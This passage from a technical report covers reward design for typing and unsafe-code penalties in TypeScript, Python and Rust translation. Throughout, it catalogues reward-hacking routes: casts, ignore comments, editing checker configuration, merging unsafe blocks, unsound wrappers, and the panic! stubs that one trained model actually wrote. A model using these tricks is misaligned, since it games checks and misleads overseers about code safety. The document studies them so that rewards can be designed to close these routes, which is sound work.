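If a catch block prints `error.name` and `error.message`, and `error` has type `any`, five identifiers are uncovered: the three occurrences of `error` and the two properties. With the recipe, only the declaration of `anyErr` is uncovered, because every later use refers to `err`, which has type `Error`.

However, JavaScript code can throw any value, including a plain string. If it throws `"timeout"`, then `err.message` is undefined, and calling a method on it crashes the program inside the error handler. The assertion raises coverage by declaring a type that the program hasn't checked.

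The README presents the recipe as a stopgap until TypeScript allows annotations on catch variables, but TypeScript has allowed them since version 4.0. TypeScript's *useUnknownInCatchVariables* recommends declaring the variable as `unknown` and testing `err instanceof Error` before using it as an error. The setting of that name makes `unknown` the default type, and the compiler's `strict` flag includes it. With the setting on, the old recipe can lower the tool's strict score because it asserts a type for an `unknown` value.

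The README is public, so a model may well have learned the recipe from it. A reward based on default coverage would score the recipe above leaving the variable as `any`. This is one of the few cases where the better code, the `instanceof` test, would also score highest, by a small margin, because it leaves nothing uncovered.

### How often coding agents add any

Whether a penalty on `any` is worthwhile depends partly on how often models write `any` without one. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared coding agents with human programmers on GitHub. The final sample contained 545 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) by five agents and 269 by humans, all involving changes to types in TypeScript.

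The agents' pull requests added `any` 2.16 times on average, compared with 0.24 times for the humans'. Lee and colleagues describe the agents as nine times more likely to introduce `any`, but these figures are average counts, not probabilities. Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.32, which researchers usually call small. If they calculated it in the standard way, the standard deviation was about 6, nearly three times the agents' average. Since counts can't be negative, this suggests that a minority of pull requests added many `any` types and most added few or none.

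The agents also differed. Cursor added 2.46 `any` types for each one it removed, and OpenAI Codex added 2.34. GitHub Copilot removed more than it added. Devin added the most in total, but it had the most pull requests in the sample. The agents therefore don't all share the tendency, though they may also have received different kinds of work.

Agents also used more assertions, including non-null assertions such as `data!`. If a reward penalized only `any`, a model trained on it could use assertions instead. This is a prediction, since Lee and colleagues did not train any models.

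Lee and colleagues also counted how many different advanced type features appeared in each pull request, including both safe constructs and assertions. The average was 2.66 for humans and ranged from 5.50 for OpenAI Codex to 6.74 for Claude Code. This difference was much larger than the one for `any`, with a Cohen's d of 1.45. They suggest that agents may use such features where they are unnecessary, but a count of features can't show which ones the code needed. The agents' counts of both safe and unsafe constructs would also be higher if their pull requests contained more typed code.

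### Testing the comparison

Lee and colleagues selected the pull requests in two stages, starting with 33,596 by agents and 5,080 by humans from a public collection called AIDev. First, a program searched the titles, descriptions and changed lines for type-related text, which left 1,083 by agents and 655 by humans. Then one instance of the language model GPT-4o judged whether each remaining pull request concerned types, and a second instance reviewed each decision.

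Text matching is a crude way to find types. When two researchers labelled 50 pull requests by hand, the first stage had found 85% of the relevant ones and classified 74% of the sample correctly. They found no mistakes in the second stage, but with a sample this small, that could easily happen even if the error rate were a few percent. Counting the word `any` also misses inferred types, so `const data = JSON.parse(text)` adds nothing to the count even though `data` has type `any`.

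The filters kept 1.6% of the agents' pull requests and 5.3% of the humans', so the samples may differ in more than who wrote the code. Lee and colleagues' definition of a type-related change included adding annotations, fixing type errors and replacing `any` with a specific type. If humans more often replaced `any` and agents more often wrote new features, that difference alone would lead humans to add fewer `any` types.

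Lee and colleagues do not report adjusting the `any` counts for the size or kind of change. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), which uses the same collection, finds relatively small differences between agents and humans in the number of lines added or changed, and a larger difference in the number of files touched. Size is therefore less likely to explain the ninefold gap, but the finding covers pull requests in general, and type-related ones may differ. Dividing each count by the number of added lines would largely show whether size explains the gap.

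A few unusual changes could also inflate an average. *AIRA* (2026), which audits code for failures such as careless exception handling, found 0.32 serious problems per human-written TypeScript file and 0.15 per file by agents. But a single file accounted for 22 of the 32 human problems, and without it the human rate fell to 0.10, below that of the agents. Lee and colleagues' result is more robust because they also used a rank-based statistical test, in which one extreme value has little influence. The test gave a p-value of about 0.0000002, which is stronger evidence that a difference exists than of how large it is.

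The acceptance rates for pull requests are poor evidence that reviewers overlook weak types. Project maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests, despite the extra `any` types, and 25.3% of the humans'. Lee and colleagues suggest that projects might be accumulating type problems unintentionally. But maintainers rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and 2.6% of the humans', so 72% of the human ones were neither accepted nor rejected. Among pull requests with a decision, maintainers accepted 52% of the agents' and 91% of the humans'.

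Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They ran code checkers on files before and after 302,600 commits by AI assistants, and attributed an issue to the assistant only if it appeared on a changed line. Unused variables were the most common issue in JavaScript and TypeScript, and `any` was not among the top five. This is weak evidence that `any` is rare, because the result depends on which rules the checker applied and the study has no human comparison group.

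Their results also show why a reward should count removals. The assistants introduced 432,748 code smells (patterns that make code harder to maintain) but fixed 439,817. Counting only additions would make this look like a large decline in quality. A penalty on `any` in edits to existing code has the same problem if it counts only additions, and would be fairer if it subtracted removals.

### Any and code quality in human projects

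Penalizing `any` makes most sense if code with less of it is better in other ways. *To Type or Not to Type?* (Bogner and Merkel, 2022) tested this on 305 TypeScript applications from GitHub, using the code checker ESLint to count explicit uses of `any` per line. The average application had about one `any` per hundred lines, and the highest rate was more than ten per hundred.

At the average density in these applications, 2.16 uses of `any` correspond to roughly 210 lines of code, and 0.24 uses to about 23 lines. An agent's pull request with 2.16 uses would therefore have a density typical of human-written TypeScript if it added 210 lines, but a far higher density if it added 20.

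Bogner and Merkel then compared the density of `any` with four measures of quality. They used Spearman's correlation, which measures, from −1 to 1, how closely two rankings agree. For all four measures, a positive value means that more `any` goes with worse quality.

| Measure | Correlation with `any` per line | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Code smells per line | 0.26 | Yes |
| Cognitive complexity per line, a measure of how hard code is to follow | 0.19 | Yes |
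| Average time to resolve a bug report | 0.17 | Yes |
| Share of commits that fix bugs | −0.04 | No |

The significant correlations are weak, and the strongest explains only about 7% of the variation in the rankings. They may also have a common cause, since experienced programmers may both avoid `any` and write simpler code. In that case, removing `any` from a program would not simplify the rest of it.

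The lack of correlation with bugs is the most awkward result for a typing penalty, since catching mistakes is the main purpose of a type checker. But the share of bug-fixing commits measures bugs only indirectly, and a team that diligently finds and fixes its bugs scores worse than one that ignores them. Bogner and Merkel identified these commits by the words "bug" and "fix" in their descriptions. In a manual check of 500, 6% fixed no bug and 8% fixed several.

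Studies of individual bugs are more favourable to TypeScript. Bogner and Merkel cite work by Gao and colleagues, who found that TypeScript would have prevented 60 of 400 bugs (15%) in JavaScript projects. This is compatible with the lack of correlation, because precise types can expose mistakes in a program even if projects with precise types don't have fewer bug fixes overall. Projects differ in many ways that affect bugs, including the complexity of their task.

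Bogner and Merkel conclude that developers "do not have to try to religiously avoid [`any`] at all cost". The same caution applies to the size of a penalty. If it is large compared with the reward for passing tests, a model could earn more reward by giving up working code for a lower `any` count. These correlations don't suggest that the trade would be worthwhile.

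## Strict compiler modes as a pass-or-fail test

With a penalty based on a count, someone must decide how much reward to subtract for each `any`. A strict mode avoids this decision by treating some weak typing as an error and keeping the reward pass-or-fail. But code with one such error then gets the same reward as code with a hundred.

### What mypy's strict mode turns on

Mypy's `--strict` option is shorthand for 13 others.

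| Options | What becomes an error |
|---|---|
| `--disallow-untyped-defs`, `--disallow-incomplete-defs` | A function with missing or partial annotations |
| `--check-untyped-defs` | A type error inside an unannotated function |
| `--disallow-untyped-calls`, `--disallow-untyped-decorators` | An annotated function that calls an unannotated one, or has an unannotated decorator |
| `--disallow-any-generics` | A bare `list` or `dict`, without the type of its contents |
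| `--disallow-subclassing-any` | A class whose parent has type Any |
| `--warn-return-any` | Returning an Any from a function that declares another type |
| `--warn-redundant-casts`, `--warn-unused-ignores` | A cast or suppression comment that has no effect |
| `--no-implicit-reexport`, `--strict-equality`, `--extra-checks` | Importing a name from a module that only imported it itself, comparisons that can never be true, and a few rarer patterns |

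With these options, a model can't pass by leaving out annotations. But according to mypy's documentation, strict mode catches type errors only "as long as intentional methods like type ignore or casting were not used". This limit is reasonable for programmers who lose type safety by accident, but training reinforces whatever passes, including deliberate casts and ignore comments.

Code that uses an explicit `Any` can also still pass. A mypy test for `--disallow-untyped-defs`, reproduced in Fuchsia's *check flags*, contains the comment "Make sure explicit Any is allowed." Strict mode rejects a parameter of type `list` but accepts `list[Any]`, although mypy's *Error codes for optional checks* describes the two as equivalent.

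The inequality from the gradual guarantee therefore still largely holds under `--strict`. Replacing all annotations with Any usually causes no error, but replacing only some of them can, for instance when a function declared to return an `int` now returns a value of type Any.

### One function under four settings

Two stricter options are not part of `--strict`. The option `--disallow-any-explicit` rejects Any in annotations, and `--disallow-any-expr` rejects every expression of type Any unless the program passes it directly to a cast or assigns it directly to a variable with an explicit annotation. The cast or annotation must name a type other than Any.

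The function that reads a port number from JSON text shows what each setting catches:

```python
from json import loads

def read_port(text: str) -> int:
    config = loads(text)
    return config["port"]
```

The last line returns Any because `loads` does. The table adds options from left to right, and each row changes only the part listed in it.

| Version of `read_port` | Default | `--strict` | Also `--disallow-any-explicit` | Also `--disallow-any-expr` |
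|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| No annotations | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| `Any` as parameter and return type | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| `return int(config["port"])` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| `config: dict[str, int] = loads(text)` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| `config = cast(dict[str, int], loads(text))` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| `# type: ignore` on every line with an error | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

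The last three versions pass every setting, but none of them would catch a port stored as the string `"8080"`. The version with `int(...)` converts it to a number, or raises an error if it can't, but fails the strictest setting because `config` still has type Any. Adding the annotation from the next row would make it pass, with or without the conversion.

The exceptions in `--disallow-any-expr` exist because values from poorly typed libraries must enter typed code somewhere. *Python type hints* (2021) gives the example of a library function that returns a dictionary with values of type Any, although its documentation or source code shows that one key always holds a date and time. A cast can record that fact, but mypy can't check whether the cast is correct.

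The exceptions also depend on where the cast is. `cast(dict[str, int], loads(text))["port"]` passes and `cast(int, loads(text)["port"])` fails, although neither is safer than the other. The second fails because it looks up a key in an `Any` value before the cast.

mpi4py's *mypy.ini*, the configuration of a Python library for parallel computing, turns on `disallow_any_expr` but leaves `disallow_any_explicit` commented out. Even a project with unusually strict settings may therefore not want to ban Any from its annotations altogether.

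### Warnings about casts and comments that do nothing

The mypy option `--warn-redundant-casts` reports a cast only if the value already has the target type. In mypy's tests, which appear in Debian's *check-warnings.test*, `cast(int, 1)` is an error and `cast(object, 1)` is not. The option therefore rejects `cast(int, 1)`, which is harmless, but accepts a false and harmful cast such as `cast(int, "80")`, because that cast changes the type.

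The option `--warn-unused-ignores` works the same way for suppression comments. It reports a comment if the line has no error to suppress, but accepts one that hides a real error. Both options help programmers remove workarounds they no longer need after upgrading mypy.

In training, the warning about unused `# type: ignore` comments would also stop a model from passing by adding one to every line. The model would have to predict which lines will fail, or run mypy first. But a comment that lists `unused-ignore` among its error codes silences the warning too, so a reward would have to reject such comments separately.

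### TypeScript's strict family and lint rules

TypeScript's `strict` option turns on nine checks, according to TypeScript's *TSConfig Reference*. Five of them remove sources of `any`. The best known, `noImplicitAny`, reports an error wherever the compiler would fall back to `any` because an annotation is missing. The other four cover `this`, caught errors, built-in iterators, and functions called through `call`, `bind` and `apply`. Three more find missing values, incompatible function parameters, and class properties that the constructor never sets. The last, `alwaysStrict`, concerns JavaScript's own strict mode and has little to do with types.

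None of the nine checks enabled by TypeScript's `strict` option forbids writing `any`. They also accept `const data = JSON.parse(text)`, which gives `data` the type `any`, because that type comes from the standard library's declaration of `JSON.parse` and not from a failure to infer a type.

Lint rules, which are checks that run separately from the compiler, fill part of this gap. The typescript-eslint project maintains a large set for TypeScript, including `no-explicit-any`, which reports every `any` written in the code, even the one in `any[]`. The project's *Avoiding anys with Linting and TypeScript* describes five more rules that report uses of an `any` value: passing it to a function, assigning it, calling it, reading one of its properties and returning it.

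The rule on assignment catches a case that the type-coverage counter misses. The line `const data: User = JSON.parse(text)` has full coverage in both of the counter's modes, but the rule reports it because `JSON.parse` returns `any`. Changing the line to `const data = JSON.parse(text) as User` avoids the report, because the asserted value has type `User`.

Another rule, typescript-eslint's *no-unsafe-type-assertion*, rejects assertions that narrow a type, and its documentation recommends type guards instead. But an unverified guard passes all these rules.

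A trainer can also change the library declarations. The ts-reset package makes `JSON.parse` return `unknown` instead of `any`, so `const data: User = JSON.parse(text)` becomes a compiler error. This catches the unchecked assignment without a lint rule, but a model can still avoid the error with a type assertion such as `JSON.parse(text) as User`.

TypeScript has its own suppression comments. By default, typescript-eslint's rule on them forbids `@ts-ignore`, which hides errors on one line, and `@ts-nocheck`, which hides them in a whole file. It allows `@ts-expect-error` with an explanation of at least three characters, so "fix" is enough. TypeScript reports an error if that comment has no error to hide, but like mypy's warning, this catches only unnecessary comments.

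### Keeping the configuration out of the model's reach

A strict mode is only as strict as its configuration, and generated code can change the configuration. When mypy's settings conflict, the order of precedence, from highest to lowest, is:

1. comments in the source file
2. configuration file sections for particular modules
3. command-line options
4. the general section of the configuration file

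Inline comments and per-module config sections override `--strict` on the command line. A generated file can begin with `# mypy: allow-untyped-defs`, a setting shown in mypy's *Inline configuration*, and leave its functions unannotated. The comment `# mypy: ignore-errors` silences all non-fatal errors. A coding agent that can edit the project could put the same settings in `mypy.ini` or `pyproject.toml`, creating the file if needed.

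Running mypy with `--config-file=` and no file name makes it ignore all configuration files. Naming a protected file makes it ignore all the others, because mypy never merges configuration files. Neither measure affects suppression comments, so the program that computes the reward must delete them before the check or reject any file that contains them. Deleting them would also make some good programs fail, such as one that correctly calls a library whose declared types are wrong.

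TypeScript reads its settings from a file called `tsconfig.json`, which can turn off each strict check individually. Even if the base configuration is protected, a file that extends it can still override its settings. Since version 7.0, the compiler will not check files named on the command line if the current directory contains a `tsconfig.json`, unless the command includes `--ignoreConfig`. A trainer can use that option and supply the settings separately.

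Excluding a file doesn't always keep it out of the check, because both mypy and TypeScript follow imports and will check the file if another file imports it. Lint rules need the same protection as compiler settings, because an `eslint-disable` comment can switch them off.

### Strict modes compared with counts

A strict mode sets a clear threshold that a model can't reach by manipulating a ratio. Padding a program with well-typed code doesn't remove its existing errors, and leaving a function unannotated causes a new error.

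The drawback is a sparser signal, especially for long programs. Suppose each function independently has a 90% chance of passing. A program with five functions then passes 59% of the time, and a program with 20 functions only 12%. A program with one faulty function gets the same reward as a program with 20, so a model gets no extra reward for reducing the number of faulty functions from 20 to one. Counting strict-mode errors would reward that improvement, but it brings back the question of how large the penalty for each error should be.

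Strict modes can also reject carefully written programs because a library lacks types. Under `--disallow-untyped-calls`, an annotated program fails if it calls an unannotated library function. A model trained this way might learn to avoid such libraries even when they suit the task. Mypy's `--untyped-calls-exclude` option exempts chosen packages, but someone has to list them. According to typescript-eslint's *no-explicit-any* documentation, programmers also sometimes need `any`, for instance when a package has no type declarations or the type system can't express what the code does. A count-based penalty can deduct a little for each of these cases, while a strict mode rejects the whole program.

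Lint rules that use type information also take longer to run. TypeScript 7.0, released in July 2026, checks and builds the code editor VS Code in 10.6 seconds, compared with 125.7 seconds for version 6. But according to Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026), this release lacks the programming interface that typescript-eslint needs, so typescript-eslint users must also keep version 6 installed. The difference in speed could matter in training, which may run the checks on thousands of programs.

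The meaning of a pass also changes between versions. According to *The --strict Compiler Option in TypeScript*, the `strict` option covered eight checks in August 2021, one fewer than now. TypeScript's *strict* warns that upgrades may bring new errors, and mypy's documentation says that the list of checks in its strict mode may change. Naming the options individually would not prevent this, because the defaults change too. For example, mypy 2.0 stopped treating Python's `bytearray` type as a kind of `bytes`, and TypeScript now turns on `strict` unless the configuration turns it off. As with the type-coverage counter, a trainer would need to keep the version constant, and for TypeScript 7.0 also the number of parallel checking processes, which in rare cases affects the result.

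## Rust: counting unsafe code in translations from C

Rust's compiler is strict without extra options. The language has no type like TypeScript's `any`, and the compiler checks how a program uses memory. Every value has one owner, and Rust frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through either any number of read-only references or a single reference that allows changes. A program that might use memory after Rust has freed it does not compile.

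Some programs need operations that the compiler can't check, and the keyword `unsafe` allows them. Akilesh, Da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Positives in Static Memory Safety Analysis of Rust Programs*, list five:

- dereferencing a raw pointer, which means reading or writing memory at an address the compiler hasn't checked
- calling an unsafe function, such as one written in C
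- accessing a global variable that can change
- implementing an unsafe trait, for instance to declare that threads can share a type
- accessing a field of a union, whose fields all occupy the same memory

The compiler's other checks still apply inside an unsafe block, so `unsafe` gives up less checking than `Any` does. But mistakes are more serious, because a Python program that uses a value of the wrong type usually stops with an exception, while a Rust program that reads through a bad pointer has undefined behavior and may crash, return garbage or expose memory to an attacker.

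### Why translated C contains so much unsafe code

The main reason to translate C into Rust is memory safety. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* that memory errors in C and C++ account for around 70% of the vulnerabilities in large codebases such as Android and Microsoft's products.

The most widely used translator, C2Rust, applies fixed rules to the syntax of the C code. A C pointer doesn't record who owns the memory or how much of it there is, so C2Rust turns every pointer into a raw pointer. *ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls the output "wholly unsafe", meaning that it behaves like the original program but is no safer.

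Global variables cause the same problem. If a C program counts printed lines in a global variable, C2Rust declares a mutable global in Rust, and every line that reads or changes it needs `unsafe`. A Rust programmer would use an atomic integer, which threads can share safely. Switching to one means editing every use of the variable, often in several files, so a tool that translates one function at a time can't do it.

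Language models can restructure code in ways that fixed rules can't, for instance by replacing a pointer with a slice, which stores a length along with the address. Early gains from rewriting C2Rust's output were modest. In *Raw Pointer Rewriting with LLMs for Translating C to Safer Rust*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to remove 18.57% of the local raw pointers in 28 projects.

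### Seven measures of unsafe code

Researchers count unsafe code in several ways. For each way, the last column of the table gives an edit that would lower the count without making the program safer.

| Measure | What it counts | Edit that lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe blocks | Regions marked `unsafe { }` | Merge neighboring blocks |
| Unsafe functions | Functions that only unsafe code may call | Remove `unsafe` from the signature and put the body in an unsafe block |
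| Unsafe lines | Source lines inside unsafe blocks | Put several statements on one line |
| Raw-pointer declarations | Types such as `*const T` and `*mut T` | Store the address as an integer |
| Raw-pointer dereferences | Reads and writes through raw pointers | Call one helper function that dereferences |
| Unsafe casts | Conversions that may break type or memory safety | Convert the value through a union |
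| Unsafe calls | Function calls inside unsafe blocks | Move the calls into a helper function |

Sim and colleagues report the last five together because a translation can improve on one but not another. The definitions also vary. *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) counts a conversion to a raw pointer as an unsafe cast, although Rust allows this conversion in safe code. *Beyond Source Code* (2026) counts every explicit cast, which would include harmless conversions between number types. *AdaTrans* (2026) uses the percentage of files with at least one unsafe block and the percentage of lines inside such blocks. Moving all unsafe code into one file would lower the first percentage but leave the second unchanged.

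The results also depend on how unsafe code is counted. *LLM4C2Rust* counts it by searching the source text with a script. Dehghan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust*, found text searches unreliable for this purpose. They also found that the counter in another system, C2SaferRust, missed unsafe code inside methods and complex statements. They therefore recalculated the figures using the Rust compiler's representation of the program.

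### What cargo-geiger counts

The best-known counting tool, cargo-geiger, reports safe and unsafe totals for functions, methods, expressions, traits and trait implementations. According to its source code on docs.rs, it counts every expression inside an unsafe block except bare names and literals. So `*p` counts as one expression, while `*items.as_ptr().add(i)` counts as three, for the dereference and the two method calls.

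According to the changelog of geiger, the library behind the tool, later versions extended the count to expressions inside unsafe functions (version 0.4.1) and functions marked `no_mangle` (version 0.4.6). This attribute keeps a function's name unchanged so that C code can call it. A translated function may need it even if its body is safe, so the count can penalize compatibility with C.

An older README for cargo-geiger lists unsafe code inside macros as a known gap. A macro is a template that the compiler expands into code, so a model could put an unsafe block in one and avoid the count. A counter that runs after macro expansion would find it. The same README recommends looking for `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, an attribute that makes the compiler reject unsafe code throughout a package. This is Rust's nearest equivalent to the strict modes of mypy and TypeScript and is just as coarse. It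 also doesn't apply to the package's dependencies, which cargo-geiger scans separately.

### Merging six blocks into one

Suppose a translated function has six unsafe blocks of two lines each, with 28 lines of safe code between them, and every line has three countable expressions. A model then merges the blocks and the safe code between them into one unsafe block of 40 lines.

| Version | Unsafe functions | Unsafe blocks | Unsafe lines | Unsafe expressions |
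|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six small blocks | 0 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| One merged block | 0 | 1 | 40 | 120 |
| The 40 lines as an unsafe function, called in eight places | 1 | 8 | 48 | 128 |
| The 40 lines in one unsafe block, inside a function with a safe signature | 0 | 1 | 40 | 120 |

Merging unsafe blocks doesn't change what the program does. A penalty on the number of blocks would encourage the merge, while a penalty on the lines or expressions inside them would discourage it. Discouraging it is better, because reviewers can find the risky operations more easily when the blocks are small. The compiler would also accept a new raw-pointer dereference anywhere in a 40-line unsafe block.

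The last two rows compare two ways of moving the 40 lines into a separate function. If the function is marked unsafe, each of its eight callers needs an unsafe block, which adds eight lines and eight expressions. The line count includes the function's body. If the function has a safe signature, its callers need no unsafe blocks, and every count is lower. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the function does with its arguments.

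### When a safe signature is justified

Programmers often hide unsafe code behind a safe signature, and Rust's developers encourage this. *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (2025) calls the practice "interior unsafe". The function itself must then prevent all undefined behavior. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) defines a safe function as sound if it cannot cause undefined behavior for any arguments that type-check, in any order of calls and on any thread that the compiler permits. A function that needs more from its caller, such as a valid pointer, must be marked unsafe.

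Here are three functions with safe signatures:

```rust
fn nth_checked(items: &[i32], i: usize) -> i32 {
    assert!(i < items.len());
    unsafe { *items.as_ptr().add(i) }
}

fn nth_unchecked(items: &[i32], i: usize) -> i32 {
    unsafe { *items.as_ptr().add(i) }
}

fn read<T: Copy>(p: *const T) -> T {
    unsafe { *p }
}
```

The first function is sound because it stops the program if the index is too large. The second is unsound because, given a list of three numbers and the index 10, it reads memory outside the list. Both have one unsafe block, one unsafe line and three unsafe expressions, so none of these counts distinguishes them. A penalty would still favor the best solution, `items[i]`, which has the same bounds check built in and needs no unsafe code.

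The third function, `read`, is the most dangerous loophole. It is unsound because safe code can create a null pointer and pass it in. A model could still replace every read through a raw pointer in a translated program with a call to `read`, which would reduce thousands of dereferences to one without adding any checks. The raw-pointer declarations would remain, which is a good reason to include them in a penalty. Wrappers in Python and TypeScript can similarly hide weak types, but they don't cause memory errors.

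Unit tests seldom expose an unsound function, because they usually call it with sensible arguments. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* counts such a function as defective even if no existing program misuses it. As an example of experts making these mistakes, Akilesh and colleagues cite a bug in the standard library's `String::retain`, which removes the characters that a caller-supplied function rejects. If that function panicked (Rust's term for stopping on an error) partway through, the string could be left with invalid text encoding, which other safe code assumes is impossible.

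A checker for unsound functions could supplement the count, but the available ones raise many false alarms. Akilesh and colleagues ran one of them, Rudra, on about 20,000 packages and classified its 4,879 warnings by hand. Only 25.6% were real bugs. They trained a classifier to filter the warnings and combined it with randomized testing, which raised the share of real bugs to 59.0%. The combined system found only about three-quarters of the real bugs, and in a reward it would still often penalize sound code.

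### Translation systems and their test results

Papers on recent systems report very large reductions in unsafe code. Dehghan and colleagues used their system, Rustine, to translate 23 C programs with DeepSeek models. *Project-Level C-to-Rust Translation via Pointer Knowledge Graphs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes PtrTrans, which analyzes how a whole project uses its pointers and gives the results to GPT-4o. Cargo-geiger counted 85 unsafe functions and expressions in PtrTrans's translations of 16 projects, compared with 141,866 for Crown, which rewrites C2Rust's output by fixed rules.

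The two evaluations share at least 12 projects, and the table shows three of the larger ones. The unsafe counts for the two systems aren't comparable, because one is a count of lines and the other is the count cargo-geiger reports.

| Project | Rustine: unsafe lines (C2Rust) | Rustine: assertions passed | PtrTrans: unsafe count (Crown) | PtrTrans: functions passing their tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
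| bzip2 | 114 (13,008) | 36 of 36 | 20 (31,394) | 62.7% |
| lodepng | 117 (13,030) | 526,159 of 683,994 | 16 (27,516) | 68.4% |
| libzahl | 1,731 (2,903) | 1,570 of 1,570 | 0 (6,436) | 69.5% |

A low unsafe count can be misleading if the translation is missing functions. When PtrTrans can't repair a function, it replaces the body with `unimplemented!()`, which contains no unsafe code and stops the program if anything calls the function. Its translation of libzahl, a library for very large integers, has an unsafe count of zero, but 30.5% of the functions are these stubs. On average, stubs made up about 14% of the functions in the six larger projects and 2% in the ten smaller ones.

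Rustine's translation of libzahl also shows why one measure of unsafe code isn't enough. It has 1 raw-pointer dereference, compared with 650 in C2Rust's translation, but only 40% fewer unsafe lines.

Rustine's translations passed 87% of the test assertions overall, but this figure appears to include repairs by a human developer, who worked on 13 of the 23 projects, including all three in the table. Two projects also supply nearly 99% of the assertions, so the overall figure is weak evidence of how the others performed. For bzip2, the tests cover only 12% of the lines in the translation. A model rewarded for passing them could delete unsafe code from the untested lines without failing a test.

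If ENCRUST, a system by Sim and colleagues, can't produce a safe version of a function that compiles and passes the tests, it restores C2Rust's unsafe version. The unsafe count stays higher, but the program remains complete, and all 15 test programs kept passing their tests. To compare ENCRUST with a system that leaves out functions it can't translate, Sim and colleagues added C2Rust's version of each missing function to that system's output before counting unsafe code. A reward could be calculated the same way, so that a model gains nothing by omitting difficult functions.

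### Two systems trained with reinforcement learning

Both systems use GRPO, a training method that samples several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Neither reward contains a term for unsafe code.

In Luo and colleagues' system, TRAVEL, the reward is

reward = 0.5 × execution reward + 0.5 × reasoning reward.

The execution reward is the share of tests passed, or −1 if the translation doesn't compile or passes no test. The reasoning reward is a second model's rating of the written reasoning and the translation. Luo and colleagues trained this model to predict how often a line of reasoning leads to code that passes the tests. Unsafe code can affect the reward only indirectly, through the reasoning examples, which follow rules such as preferring references over raw pointers.

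TRAVEL's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model translated 68.35% of 515 programming problems correctly before reinforcement learning and 71.07% after, and it used no unsafe code either time. Results on harder code were mixed. The table shows the share of translations that contain unsafe code, before and after reinforcement learning, for 100 functions from Huawei and 107 from the Linux kernel.

| Model | Huawei functions | Linux functions |
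|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 11% → 5% | 9% → 10% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 10% → 19% | 27% → 24% |
| CodeGemma, 7 billion parameters | 7% → 3% | 5% → 8% |

The share rose in three cases and fell in three, and the averages barely changed. Luo and colleagues report average reductions of about 13 percentage points, but most of the baselines in that comparison are models they prompted without training. With only 100 functions, the increase from 10% to 19% could be partly due to chance. These functions had no tests, so it's unclear whether the safer translations were correct. The results are consistent with a reward that neither penalizes nor favors unsafe code.

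Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for their system, DepTrans, with the reward

reward = 1 / (1 + number of compiler errors) + test pass rate.

For code that couldn't be run, the reward used CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity to a reference translation, instead of the pass rate. With the full reward, 60.7% of the translations compiled and 43.5% were correct. With only the compiler term, 97.9% compiled but none were correct, because the model wrote trivial function bodies such as `panic!`, which stops the program. The paper does not report how much unsafe code the model wrote.

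A penalty on unsafe code would not have prevented this, since `panic!` is safe. Under the full reward, a large penalty could bring the problem back. A stub that compiles but passes no tests scores 1, and a fully working translation scores 2. If the working translation uses unsafe code and the penalty exceeds 1, the stub scores higher. An unsafe translation that passes 40% of its tests scores 1.4 before the penalty, so any penalty above 0.4 puts it below the stub.

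One way to avoid this is to multiply the test pass rate by (1 − penalty), with a penalty between 0 and 1, instead of subtracting the penalty from the total. Any compiling translation that passes a test then scores higher than the stub. This is a proposal, untested in either system.

Even a tiny penalty can have a large effect in GRPO, because the method divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight translations all compile and pass every test, but four contain unsafe code. Whether the penalty is 0.01 or 0.5, the safe translations get a normalized score of +1 and the others −1. The size of the penalty matters mainly when the translations also differ in correctness.

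### How much unsafe code to allow

A target of zero unsafe code would penalize a lot of ordinary Rust. According to Akilesh and colleagues, 25–30% of the packages on crates.io, Rust's public package registry, contain at least one unsafe block. The standard library uses unsafe code to build basic types such as `Vec`, a growable list, and `Mutex`, a lock that stops threads from changing a value at the same time. *KaPilot* (2026) describes safe functions built on unsafe code as pervasive there. Programs also need unsafe code to call C libraries and sometimes to run faster.

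The cargo-geiger README, *cargo geiger*, describes the tool's statistics as input to an audit, not as a safety score. An early README quotes a programmer who says that a package with two or three unsafe expressions may be quick to audit, while auditing the 1,025 in the web framework actix-web would be a huge job. An auditor must also read the safe code that the unsafe code relies on. For example, if an unsafe block trusts a stored length, a safe function that sets the wrong length can cause a memory error.

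For programming exercises, zero unsafe code may be a reasonable target, and `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` would enforce it. For other programs, a trainer could allow a fixed share of unsafe code, but the right share is hard to choose. The tool count-unsafe, built on the same library as cargo-geiger, counts 238 unsafe expressions out of 50,672 (0.5%) in the source code of Cargo, Rust's package manager. For actix-web, the share based on the earlier figure is 2.7%. A program that mostly calls C libraries might need far more.

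A better target might be the amount of unsafe code in a trusted translation of the same program:

penalty = weight × max(0, unsafe expressions − unsafe expressions in the reference) / lines of C.

If the reference has 4 unsafe expressions and the model's translation of a 200-line C program has 10, the excess is 6, or 0.03 per line. Dividing by the length of the C code, as *Beyond Source Code* does for its unsafe counts, prevents a model from lowering the penalty by padding the translation. However, someone must supply good references. Feng and colleagues collected only 310 training examples from projects with both a C and a Rust version, compared with 2,370 standalone functions.

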